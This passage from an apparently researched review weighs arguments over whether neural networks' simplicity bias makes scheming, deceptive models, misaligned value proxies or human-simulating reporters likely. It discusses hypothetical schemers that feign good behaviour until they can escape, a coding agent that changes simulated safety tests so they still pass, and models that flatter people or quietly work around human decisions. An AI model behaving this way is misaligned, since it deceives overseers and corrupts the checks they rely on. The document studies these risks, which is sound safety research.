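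Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If a die were equally likely to come to rest at any angle, it would often stand on a corner. If we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. They conclude that we can't infer from the number of possible schemers how likely training is to produce one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes the same weakness in its definition of a counting argument, which applies only "absent any strong reason to expect" the rarer outcome.

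Hubinger replied that the count should be over the programs or parameter settings that produce each function, instead of giving every function (a complete table of inputs and outputs) equal weight, as the parody does. Simple functions then get a much larger share, as in the parameter-function map.

Hubinger illustrated the point with a set of data points that lie on a line. With made-up numbers, suppose a program is written on a 100-bit tape by tossing a coin for each bit. If a program that draws the line takes 30 bits, the other 70 can be anything, so 2^70 tapes draw the line. A program that memorises the points might take 60 bits to store them and 20 more to specify what it does everywhere else. Those 20 bits can be filled in about a million ways, which are the ones counted in the parody. But each of these programs leaves only 20 bits free, so together they account for 2^40 tapes. A random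 tape is therefore about a billion times as likely to hold the line program as a memorising one.

The same calculation applies to goals. If almost any goal would lead a capable model to scheme, then the bits that specify the goal can take almost any value. Schemers as a group need only the right bits for the rest of the model, while a well-behaved model also needs the right bits for its goal. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay concluded that counting schemers and measuring their simplicity are two ways of making one argument. On this view, networks can generalise well and still scheme, and the parody does not refute the counting argument.

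Belrose and Pope were not persuaded. In the same exchange, Belrose pointed out that training adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed size and running time, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. He said the right measure is the distribution of starting parameters, and that an argument using it would no longer be a counting argument. Hubinger said that he had used programs only to show where the parody went wrong. He would be happy to count over a network's actual parameters, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it. The experiments on random parameters have measured the bias in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which are much simpler than a network that could have a goal.

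Carlsmith defended his looser version with an analogy. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, you should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. You then learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong answer about that day, but this tells you little about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise shows that training is biased towards some solutions. To conclude that it is also biased against schemers, we need to know which properties it favours and whether schemers lack them.

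Belrose and Pope also parody the argument that simplicity favours scheming. In their version, a network that overfits could do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same answer, so simplicity should favour overfitting. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated rule isn't simple. A schemer doesn't obviously need such a switch, because it pursues the same goal throughout and only its circumstances change.

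### The sudden turn

Belrose and Pope also argue that networks' known inductive biases are evidence against schemers. Networks prefer low-frequency functions, but a schemer has to behave well while it thinks people are testing it, then change its behaviour when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. So two nearly identical inputs would have to produce very different outputs. Transformers' trouble with parity shows that a bias against such functions can stop a network from learning a rule at all.

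But the strength of this argument depends on how simplicity is measured. Rare exceptions barely change average sensitivity, which is why the guest list scored so low. If a rule has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and we reverse its output for one in a million combinations of them, its average sensitivity changes by at most 0.002. By this measure, a schemer that waits for a very rare opportunity is almost as simple as a model that never defects. A measure based on the steepest change in the output could distinguish the two much more clearly.

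A network that has learned to tell tests from real use could turn a subtle sign in the text into a strong internal signal, and its output could then change smoothly with that signal. Ordinary tasks also need sharp changes in output. Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, and language models often handle this correctly. A preference for low frequencies could make a sudden turn less likely, but Belrose and Pope give the argument only a few lines and do not estimate how large the effect is.

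A related argument is that deep networks behave in some ways like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. This is less reassuring for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, since they can spread a long chain of reasoning over many passes through the network.

### Search as a compressed policy

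A preference for simplicity could also give a network a goal it would not otherwise have. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues argue that complex tasks may favour a network that searches for good actions over one that stores a separate response to each situation, because the search procedure can be much shorter than the list of responses it replaces.

For example, a network that gives directions in a town with 1,000 four-way junctions could store the best turn for every combination of starting point and destination. That takes about a million entries of two bits each, or two million bits. It could instead store a map and search for routes. A list of each junction's four neighbours takes about 40,000 bits, and a route-finding program might add a few thousand more. The map and program together are over forty times shorter than the stored turns, and if a road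 closes, the network needs only a small change to the map.

A search procedure needs some way to rank the options it considers. The route-finder in the example ranks them by distance to the destination. A more general system could rank them by an internal goal, and training would test only whether that goal led to good actions on the training examples. A small change to the goal could then redirect the whole search without making the network much more complicated. This makes the argument relevant to scheming, but it doesn't show that a network that searches will scheme. The route-finder searches without any intent to deceive. To scheme, it would also need a goal that extends beyond training and an understanding of how training could change that goal.

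Description length may not be the measure that matters. Looking up a stored answer takes one step, whereas a search may have to consider thousands of routes, so a preference for speed would favour a list of stored answers. Many networks could also do well enough with a few heuristics that have a shorter description than either the list or the search.

Belrose and Pope doubt that a network would keep its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that such flexibility is inefficient because the network has to retain information that is useless for its present goal but might serve another. A specialised network can take advantage of the regularities in its own task. They also think that a simple internal objective need not make the whole system pursue that objective. For example, a hospital system might use a language model to propose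 plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the system might tell the staff to clean the room forever and never operate. This bad plan would come from a flaw in the classifier, not from a scheme to abolish lawsuits.

The hospital example shows that an internal score can fall well short of a goal in the ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence about a system that developers train for long projects, where success may depend on pursuing the same end in many different ways. Carlsmith replied that people pursue goals like this all the time. For example, someone who wants to go to New York buys a plane ticket because they can represent the goal and see that the ticket helps. If AI systems become goal-directed in that way, he thinks, we can't dismiss their goals as mere descriptions of their behaviour.

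### How much a simple goal saves

Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes that the network already has a detailed model of the world and a general ability to plan. In a toy analysis from 2022, which Carlsmith discusses, a network's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, its planning procedure and its goal. Only the goal differs between a schemer and a well-behaved model. The well-behaved model needs the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. The schemer can have whatever long-term goal is simplest and doesn't need to store good behaviour as a goal, because it can work out from its knowledge of the world that it should behave well for now.

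Carlsmith thinks schemers may well have this simplicity advantage, but that it is probably tiny. To get a cautious upper limit, he supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

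Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to pretend to be honest. If both models already contain the concept, the well-behaved one's goal can be just a pointer to it. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 (about a million billion) concepts that could serve as goals. A pointer to any one of them needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer's goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

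Fifty bits is a negligible share of a model with a trillion parameters, but saving them may not have a negligible effect on the odds that training produces a schemer. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, as in the strongest version of the result about random parameters, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. But the explanation for simplicity bias that Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses and so improves the model's performance. Fifty spare parameters would improve a trillion-parameter model very little. His conclusion that the saving is small therefore depends on why training favours simplicity, as well as on how many bits the schemer saves.

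The intended goal may also be simple, since collecting gold coins, for example, does not require an agent to understand all of human morality. Carlsmith notes that if simplicity were strong enough to determine a schemer's goal, we might expect some very odd goals. An agent trained only to collect coins could end up wanting to maximise hydrogen if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of this prediction. One could reply that goals connected to training are simpler for the network to adopt, but this would also favour the intended goal.

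### What the extra reasoning costs

Carlsmith's best guess is that a schemer loses more from its extra reasoning than it gains from its simpler goal. As a rough comparison, he considers a network that can carry out at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide that it should perform well, it diverts at least 0.1% of the available computation from the task. On the cautious estimate, its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, a percentage a thousand times smaller.

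But the two percentages measure different things, and nobody knows how much computation counts the same as one parameter in gradient descent. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its main task and might then lose almost nothing. A model with a memory could do the reasoning once and reuse the conclusion that it should behave well. But storing that conclusion would take up parameters, and gradient descent might then keep the stored habit of good behaviour and remove the goal that produced it.

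Checking for a chance to escape would probably take more effort than deciding to behave well. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a state where the police watch everyone and set traps. If the schemer checks too often, its work suffers and training corrects it. If it waits too long, people may improve their safeguards, perhaps with its help. Active sabotage is harder still. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act just like a loyal employee, but a saboteur had to avoid getting caught.

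Developers may be able to increase these disadvantages by putting a model under time pressure, limiting its computation or making it reason in text that people can read, though this could also make the model less useful. One participant in the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay argued that speed will matter less as networks grow, because larger networks have room for algorithms that take more computation. Training could then produce the simplest algorithm even if it would have been too slow for a smaller network.

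A schemer might also do worse because it cares about something other than the task. Carlsmith imagines two people who spend a million years stacking bricks. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the money at the end so he can make paperclips. The first seems likely to develop better habits and a better feel for the work. In the same way, a model with many heuristics tuned to its task might beat a model that has to work out how to do the task by reasoning from some distant goal. Carlsmith finds this speculative and gives it little weight.

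He also warns that all these differences could be too small to matter. How early the developers stop training, or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning, could have a larger effect than a 0.1% saving in computation.

### An example in bits

The arguments about goals and concealment are easier to compare if we measure both effects in bits of description length. Suppose a solution's probability before training is proportional to 2^(−description length), and a schemer and a well-behaved model fit the training data equally well. If the schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter, this makes the schemer 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. If its machinery for planning and concealment takes 30 extra bits, this makes it about a billion times less likely. With both effects combined, the well-behaved model is about 1,000 times as likely as the schemer.

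| Bits saved on the goal | Extra bits for concealment | Which model is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | schemer, by about a million to 1 |
| 20 | 10 | schemer, by about 1,000 to 1 |
| 20 | 30 | well-behaved model, by about 1,000 to 1 |
| 50 | 30 | schemer, by about a million to 1 |

The same calculation can include the number of goals that lead to scheming. If a million goals of equal length would all lead to it, their total probability is a million times that of any one of them, which equals the probability of a single goal about 20 bits shorter.

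A difference of a few bits can reverse the result, and nobody has measured how many bits a goal or its concealment takes in any large network. Twenty bits is less than three characters of plain text, so an informal judgement about which goal "sounds simpler" isn't precise enough to decide the question. Pretraining makes the estimate harder because the model may already have learned most of what either requires. When Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what deceptive alignment was, it gave a detailed explanation. A model that has learned from human writing how people deceive each other might need very few extra bits to do so itself. It has also learned a great deal about honesty, which could reduce the bits needed for the intended goal too.

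The calculation also assumes that the schemer performs exactly as well as the other model. If its extra reasoning instead raised its loss by just 0.00001 per example, its odds would fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, after a million examples. This would reverse the result in the second row of the table but not in the last. The increase in loss from extra reasoning could therefore matter more than the length of the goal, even if it is too small for developers to notice, provided that gradient descent behaves enough like a Bayesian learner to respond to it.

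Little has been measured, so estimates of the probability of scheming vary widely. Carlsmith puts it at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks. He gives the simplicity argument little independent weight in this estimate. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two estimates assume different conditions, so part of the gap may come from doubts about whether AI systems will have the relevant kind of goals.

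### Systems that only imitate people

The case against scheming is stronger for a system that learns only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a system would probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human. Training pushes the system to become indistinguishable from people, so anyone who expects it to behave so differently has to explain how training would fail.

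A preference for simplicity might lead a model trained to imitate people to pursue goals in ways people wouldn't, according to an argument that Cohen and Hutter attribute to a 2019 post by the researcher David Krueger. The instruction "achieve X" is often simpler than "achieve X the way a human would". If people in the training data usually pursue X competently, the model might learn the simpler rule and pursue X as effectively as possible. For almost any X, that could involve taking control of all available resources.

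Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler rule doesn't fit the data. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but isn't taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. A model that predicted such a takeover would be wrong about every person in the training data. The imitator could learn to act like a human in most situations and optimally in a few, but specifying those few would take extra bits. Developers also couldn't accidentally train it on purely optimal actions, because people don't know which actions are optimal.

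The rule "achieve X" takes fewer bits to describe but makes errors throughout the data, so a more accurate rule should be favoured after enough examples. This argument works well against a rule that is wrong about ordinary human behaviour, but less well against one that departs from human behaviour only in situations the data do not cover. One reply to Cohen and Hutter was that we have no examples of people who suddenly acquired power over everyone else, so we don't know what a faithful imitation of a human would do in that position.

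Cohen and Hutter also question whether a hidden agent inside an imitator would understand enough to scheme. To help the network predict what a person will do next, the agent only needs to know how its choices affect the computation, which ends as soon as the network makes its prediction. A schemer would also need to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth and that it will still exist after its parameters change, and those beliefs take additional bits. This weakens Hubinger's claim that a schemer can work out the rest once it has a simple goal, at least for a network that never observes its own actions affecting the world.

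Hubinger's view on this point is similar to Cohen and Hutter's. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger is comparatively optimistic about avoiding scheming when language models are only learning to predict text, partly because "minimise prediction error" is itself a very simple goal. Hubinger has said he worries more about what happens after pretraining.

Today's leading language models are trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score, so it can learn behaviour that no human showed it. Cohen and Hutter say their argument does not cover such systems when they plan over the long term, and they think regulators should restrict these long-term planners. Developers commonly try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the system for straying too far from the original predictive model. *RL, but don't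 do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can become unreliable when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person or policy. An uncertain predictor has to assign some probability to behaviour the trusted person would never choose, and a system seeking a high score can exploit this.

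## Arguments about whether a simplified version of human values is safe

Even if training doesn't give a model hidden goals, the model may learn only a simplified version of the behaviour its developers wanted. This could harm people if the simplified version omits something important, particularly if the model is very good at pursuing what remains. Critics reply that human values may not be hard for a network to learn, or that small errors in the learned values may do little damage.

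### What a shorter rule leaves out

The log-odds formula suggests that the kind of heuristic Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe would lack the parts of a long specification that make a solution much more complex but rarely affect the loss. Rules for rare cases, including some emergencies, fit that description.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give an example from self-driving cars. A network learns to drive by predicting the paths human drivers take. On a wide road, drivers choose slightly different positions, and the network's loss rises a little whenever it wrongly estimates how much they vary. Suppose model A predicts these variations better than model B, but assigns equal probability to hitting a rare hazard and driving around it. Model A can still have the lower average loss.

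This can easily happen. In a hypothetical case where a hazard appears in one scene out of 100,000, giving the safe path a probability of only 50% adds about 0.7 to the loss in that scene, or 0.000007 per scene on average. Model A more than offsets this if it lowers the loss on ordinary roads by 0.00001. A large enough network could learn to handle both well, but one with limited capacity or data lowers its loss more by learning the ordinary roads.

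Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would replace the single loss with many separate requirements, each with its own data and passing mark. Once the network predicts ordinary driving well enough, further gains there can't offset a failure to avoid hazards. Developers would also test the network on requirements it hadn't trained on. About 3,500 new requirements are enough, with the simpler of the two methods they analyse, to measure the gap between the network's performance on old and new requirements to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. But developers have to draw these new requirements at random from a population that captures what people want, and how to build such a population is an open problem.

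Developers may also simplify a model after training. To run it on a phone or a robot, they often delete some of its parameters or store them less precisely, which tends to reduce its performance somewhat. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to make the problem worse. They also worry about accurate patterns that people wouldn't want a model to act on, which more data would only confirm. For example, a system far more capable than people might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and start to work around them without openly contradicting anyone.

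### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by goals that inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". In one of his examples, an alien species shares nearly all our values but gets bored much less easily. It might spend most of its resources repeating a single wonderful experience with trivial variations. He has also compared values to a phone number, because dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you meant to call.

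*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The amount of damage depends on how the values differ. Suppose a system divides 100 units of a hospital's budget between staff and medicines. Patients need both, so the value to them is the square root of staff × medicines.

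| What the system maximises | Staff | Medicines | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(staff × medicines), the intended goal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| the same, with medicines weighted twice as heavily as staff | 33 | 67 | 47 |
| staff + 1.01 × medicines | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With the wrong weights, patients lose about 6% of the value. The last goal is simpler and still includes both staff and medicines, but it leaves out the fact that each is useless without the other. A 1% preference for medicines is then enough to leave the hospital with no staff.

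Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove conditions under which such errors can be disastrous. In their models, training guarantees that an agent's values resemble human values in a specific way, and the agent then optimises the world for its own values. They call any values that meet the guarantee a proxy. A proxy is catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

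In the first model, the world has a finite number of states, and training limits the share of states that the agent values differently from people. If people consider no state perfect, one error can be enough to cause a total catastrophe. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent could agree with people about the other three and still rate the crash highest. If people consider some states perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, a total catastrophe requires the agent to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 50 perfect states out of 1,000, an error rate below 5.1% rules that out.

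In the second model, the world is continuous and values change smoothly from one state to the next. As long as some error remains possible, a catastrophic proxy always exists, however closely training matches the agent's values to human values.

In the third, the agent cares about everything that people care about, and always wants more of each good thing, but may make different trade-offs than people would. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices all satisfaction to serve more meals. An outcome is efficient if no good thing can increase without another decreasing. Optimizing a proxy of this kind can reduce human value to a given level if and only if people would value some efficient outcome that low. This result requires the range of possible outcomes to be bounded, and total catastrophe also requires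 the range to have an unusual shape.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the guarantee is strong. Estimating the danger would require assigning a probability to each proxy. Simplicity is an obvious basis for these probabilities, but Cross and colleagues note that the estimate would then depend on the choice of programming language.

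A preference for simplicity may even make a learner less likely to adopt the proxies in some of Cross and colleagues' proofs. In the continuous world, the proof takes human values and adds a narrow spike that makes the worst state look like the best. Specifying the spike should take extra bits, so a learner that favours short rules should tend to leave it out. The simplified goals that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about instead leave out part of what people value, like the hospital goal that ignored patients' need for both staff and medicines. Cross and colleagues' third model allows both these goals and more complicated ones, so it doesn't settle how dangerous the simple ones are.

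*On the fragility of values*, a post from the same online community as Yudkowsky's essay, argues more hopefully that values are "reasonably robust" once someone has fully spelled them out, and that the fragile step is defining them. If a system maximises human value plus an unrelated goal that can add at most one unit, it will never sacrifice more than one unit of human value, however powerful it is. This holds because the error is small in every state. Training usually ensures only that the average error on the training inputs is small, so the error could still be very large in a rare state, and a powerful optimiser may seek out that state.

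### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system reaches them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns a high score by reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could score better by loosening the limits that trigger them and changing the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be very unlikely to create that risk.

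Developers could forbid this strategy once they had thought of it, but they couldn't list every such strategy in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of bits a safe objective needs. The limit is roughly the number of bits it takes to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective has to cover in case the others are unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

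These figures are guesses, and different guesses can change the conclusion. In the simplest version of the model, if one outcome in a thousand is safe and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, an objective needs nearly 10 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte, to lead to safe outcomes 99% of the time. Developers already train language models on far more text than that, though only some of it contains information about what people want.

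The proof also assumes that knowing how much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that people value equally, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. Real preferences have more structure than this. For example, anyone who knows that people dislike blackouts in Lyon can guess that they also dislike blackouts in Leeds.

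### Honest answers and convincing answers

Simplicity could also favour the wrong rule when developers train a model to answer questions about what it knows. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in their report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They see the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

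In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in training. A direct translator reports what the AI knows about the diamond. A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

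The human simulator needs a model of how people interpret video, which doesn't have to grow as the AI becomes more capable. The direct translator needs something like a dictionary from the AI's concepts to ours, which may get longer as the AI's picture of the world becomes more detailed and less familiar. If the simulator takes a million bits and each dictionary entry takes 500, the direct translator is half as long as the simulator with 1,000 entries, but five times as long with 10,000. A bias towards simplicity might then help with weak systems and do harm with the most capable ones.

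One argument for expecting the direct translator to be simpler is that it can use what the AI has already worked out, whereas a human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning from the video. This would help most if the AI's concepts were close to human ones. Nobody has measured the complexity of the two rules in a system capable enough for the problem to matter.

Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator even if the direct translator is simpler. Suppose people are fooled, and so give the wrong answer, in one training case out of 10,000. The simulator predicts their mistake, while the translator needs, say, 10 extra bits to account for it each time. If the translator starts with an advantage of 1,000 bits, that advantage is gone after a million examples, and more data of the same kind then favours the simulator.

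ARC's *ELK prize results*, a review of contest entries on the problem, describes a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. The proposal compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has hacked the camera. The video is identical in both, so a human simulator has to give the same answers, while a direct translator would answer differently. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the diamond.

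The human simulator can mislead people without having a hidden goal. It is a shortcut, like classifying the birds in Waterbirds by whether the background shows water, and its errors occur in the cases where people most need help.

### Errors of skill and errors of value

Nate Soares argues in the essay *A central AI alignment problem* that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. If he is right, the simplicity bias that helps networks apply their skills to new situations may not do the same for good values. More recent versions of the argument rest on differences in how errors in capabilities and alignment get corrected.

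Suppose a coding model has picked up a false belief about how a database stores dates. Programs it writes for the database crash or give impossible results, and a capable model can trace the fault and fix it. Any goal that requires a working program gives the model a reason to do so. Now suppose the model has also learned to flatter people. Flattery doesn't crash programs, and users may enjoy it. If the model notices that it flatters people, it will judge this tendency by the values it already has, which may include pleasing people.

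The usual analogy is with human evolution. Evolution gave people eyes that often weaken with age and a sex drive that used to lead reliably to children. People correct their eyesight with glasses because they want to see. They also use contraception, and few regard this as a malfunction to fix.

A related argument is that training may favour the wrong values. General skill lowers the loss on almost any task, even a badly designed one, so developers who make mistakes can still get a more capable model, whereas good values lower the loss only if the feedback rewards them. If the people rating a model's answers slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a sincere model will score worse than an agreeable one. The data then favour the unwanted rule, as they may have done with the surgical ink around skin lesions. A stronger bias towards simplicity would fix this only if the sincere rule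 were simpler by enough to make up for its lower score.

However, a model could treat errors in its values as errors if it already had the goal of acting as people intend. A user's complaint would then be evidence of a mistake, just as a crash is. Developers would first have to give the model that goal and make it strong enough to override its other goals. This is the original problem again, but it might be easier to solve in this form, since the goal of finding out what people want could be much simpler than everything they want. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest letting systems keep learning people's preferences while in use, although their results cover only objectives fixed in advance.

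The analogy with evolution is also weak in places. Evolution is a process without intentions, so it could not inspect people's brains or try to make them care about spreading their genes as such. Developers can test a model, notice that it flatters people and change its training. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of what happens without intervention than as a prediction that intervention will fail.

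There is a little evidence that good behaviour can fail to spread. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training a model on documents meant to shape its alignment. The training affected behaviour in tests close to the documents, but the effect faded in more realistic tests of chat and agent tasks. The study covered one method on one model, and it doesn't show whether a skill taught the same way would have spread further.

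### Human values as a ready-made concept

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, challenges the premise that human values are hard for a network to represent. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he suggests that a system trained to predict the world may learn human values because they help explain so much of what people do. He thinks the world contains natural abstractions, which are summaries that many different learners would arrive at because they are useful for prediction. The concept of a tree is a plausible example. If human values are another, a pretrained model may already have a concept of them, and a little further training might be enough to connect that concept to the model's behaviour.

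This would greatly weaken the argument from complexity. Carlsmith's estimate that a pointer to an existing concept takes no more than 50 bits would apply to human values too, however long their full description is. Marklund and colleagues' proof assumes that preferences about different outcomes are unrelated, but this assumption would also be weaker, since a single concept would give the model information about all of them.

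But a model that predicts people well probably also has a concept of what they will approve of. A pointer to approval should be about as short as a pointer to values, so a bias towards simplicity gives little reason to expect one over the other. Which one the model learns depends on the feedback, which favours approval whenever people approve of something bad for them. This is the same problem as the human simulator. Training might also teach the model to behave well in many separate situations without connecting that behaviour to either concept.

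The model's concept of human values might also be too coarse. A rough idea of what people want is enough to predict most of what they write, but it may not be enough if a powerful system uses it to choose between outcomes that nobody has written about. Wentworth's reply refutes the claim that training must simplify human values because they take too many bits to encode. It does not settle whether training will select the right concept, or whether that concept is accurate enough to optimise.

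### Small errors without extreme optimisation

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions whether small differences in values lead to disaster. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that a human face also has many details that must all be right, yet image models learn to produce convincing faces. People's values also differ, and we don't usually expect a future shaped by someone else's values to be worthless.

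Her comparison with faces shows that networks can learn complicated things in detail. But an image model usually produces typical faces, and doesn't search for the image that scores highest on some measure of how face-like it is. When researchers search for the image that a classifier most confidently labels as an object, they can get a pattern no person would recognise.

The hospital example shows how much the strength of optimisation matters. Suppose the system has the faulty goal of maximising staff + 1.01 × medicines, but considers only some ways to split the budget.

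| How the system chooses a split | Average value to patients |
|---|---|
| at random | 39 |
| the best of 10 random splits, by its own goal | 25 |
| at random from the top 10% of splits, by its own goal | 20 |
| the best of 1,000 random splits, by its own goal | 3 |
| the best possible split, by its own goal | 0 |

The third row shows a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share of its options. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as a possible way forward. In this example, patients still do worse than under a random split, because the faulty goal contains no useful information about how to divide the money. With a better goal, mild optimisation can help. Marklund and colleagues prove, under two conditions, that for any limit on how much information an objective contains, optimising some objective within that limit does better than the best policy chosen without any information.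 The optimisation must be weak enough, and some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand must turn out better than others.

A reply to *On the fragility of values* also argued that a system can produce plenty of something without trying to maximise it. Modern economies emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, although that isn't their purpose. Something that people value might survive in the same way, as a by-product of whatever the system is optimising for, though by-products can also be harmful, as carbon dioxide is.

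Grace disputes the premise of extreme optimisation. This reply succeeds for systems that choose among familiar options or stay close to what people already do, because the proofs of catastrophe don't cover them. It is less reassuring about the most ambitious uses of AI, in which developers want a system to find strategies that people would never have considered. Marklund and colleagues note that holding a system back for safety also limits the value it can produce. The car that misjudges rare hazards could also kill someone without extreme optimisation.

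### Many heuristics instead of one goal

Arguments about fragile values usually assume that an agent has a single goal and pursues it as far as it can. Alex Turner disputes this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. It doesn't follow that the agent wants reward or whatever the reward was supposed to measure. An agent trained to tidy a house may learn to pick up clothes when it sees them on the floor and to load the dishwasher after meals, without having the goal of maximum tidiness.

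Such an agent has less reason to pursue a proxy to extremes. Its habit of picking up clothes does nothing when there are no clothes on the floor, so it wouldn't lead the agent to lock the family out of the house to keep it tidy. Turner's account also weakens the claim that training will lead an agent to exploit every flaw in the feedback. An agent that never tries hiding the mess in a cupboard never gets a reward for it, even if hiding it would earn the highest score.

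Turner's reply works against anyone who infers an agent's goal directly from its reward. A flaw in the reward makes some bad behaviour possible, but what the agent learns also depends on what it does during training. The reply is weaker when training involves very many attempts, because an agent that finds an exploit even occasionally can learn to repeat it.

A collection of heuristics can still do harm. The tidying agent might throw away a pile of documents because, in training, paper on the floor was always rubbish. Two heuristics can also conflict in situations that training didn't cover, and the result then depends on which is stronger. An agent that works on long projects has to resolve many such conflicts, and it could do so by developing more general goals. It is still unclear whether trained systems do this. Marklund and colleagues note that a system whose parameters are fixed after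 training isn't explicitly maximising an objective, and they leave the question of when such a system is safe to future work.

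## Controlled experiments with image classifiers and game-playing agents

Researchers can test some of these arguments on a small scale. They train a network on data that fits both the intended rule and a simpler one, then test it on data where the two rules give different answers to see which one it follows. The coloured-digit test of the two-part code worked this way. Other researchers have used photographs, artificial data and video games.

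### Digits joined to photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by joining a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck. A network could sort the images by the digit, by the vehicle or by both. The digit is the simpler cue because each digit looks much the same from one image to the next, while the cars and trucks vary in colour, angle and background.

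Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified new images almost perfectly. They then swapped the digits at random among the test images. The networks' scores for separating the two classes fell from 1.0, which is perfect, to about 0.5, which is chance. Swapping the vehicles instead left the scores at 1.0. The networks had not used the vehicles at all, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when the researchers trained it on the vehicles alone. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

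As with the stars and moons, nothing in the data showed which cue was intended. The networks' preference for the digit was surprisingly extreme, and even their confidence hardly changed when the vehicle contradicted it. Shah and colleagues point out that this could defeat safety checks that look for unusual uncertainty in a model's output.

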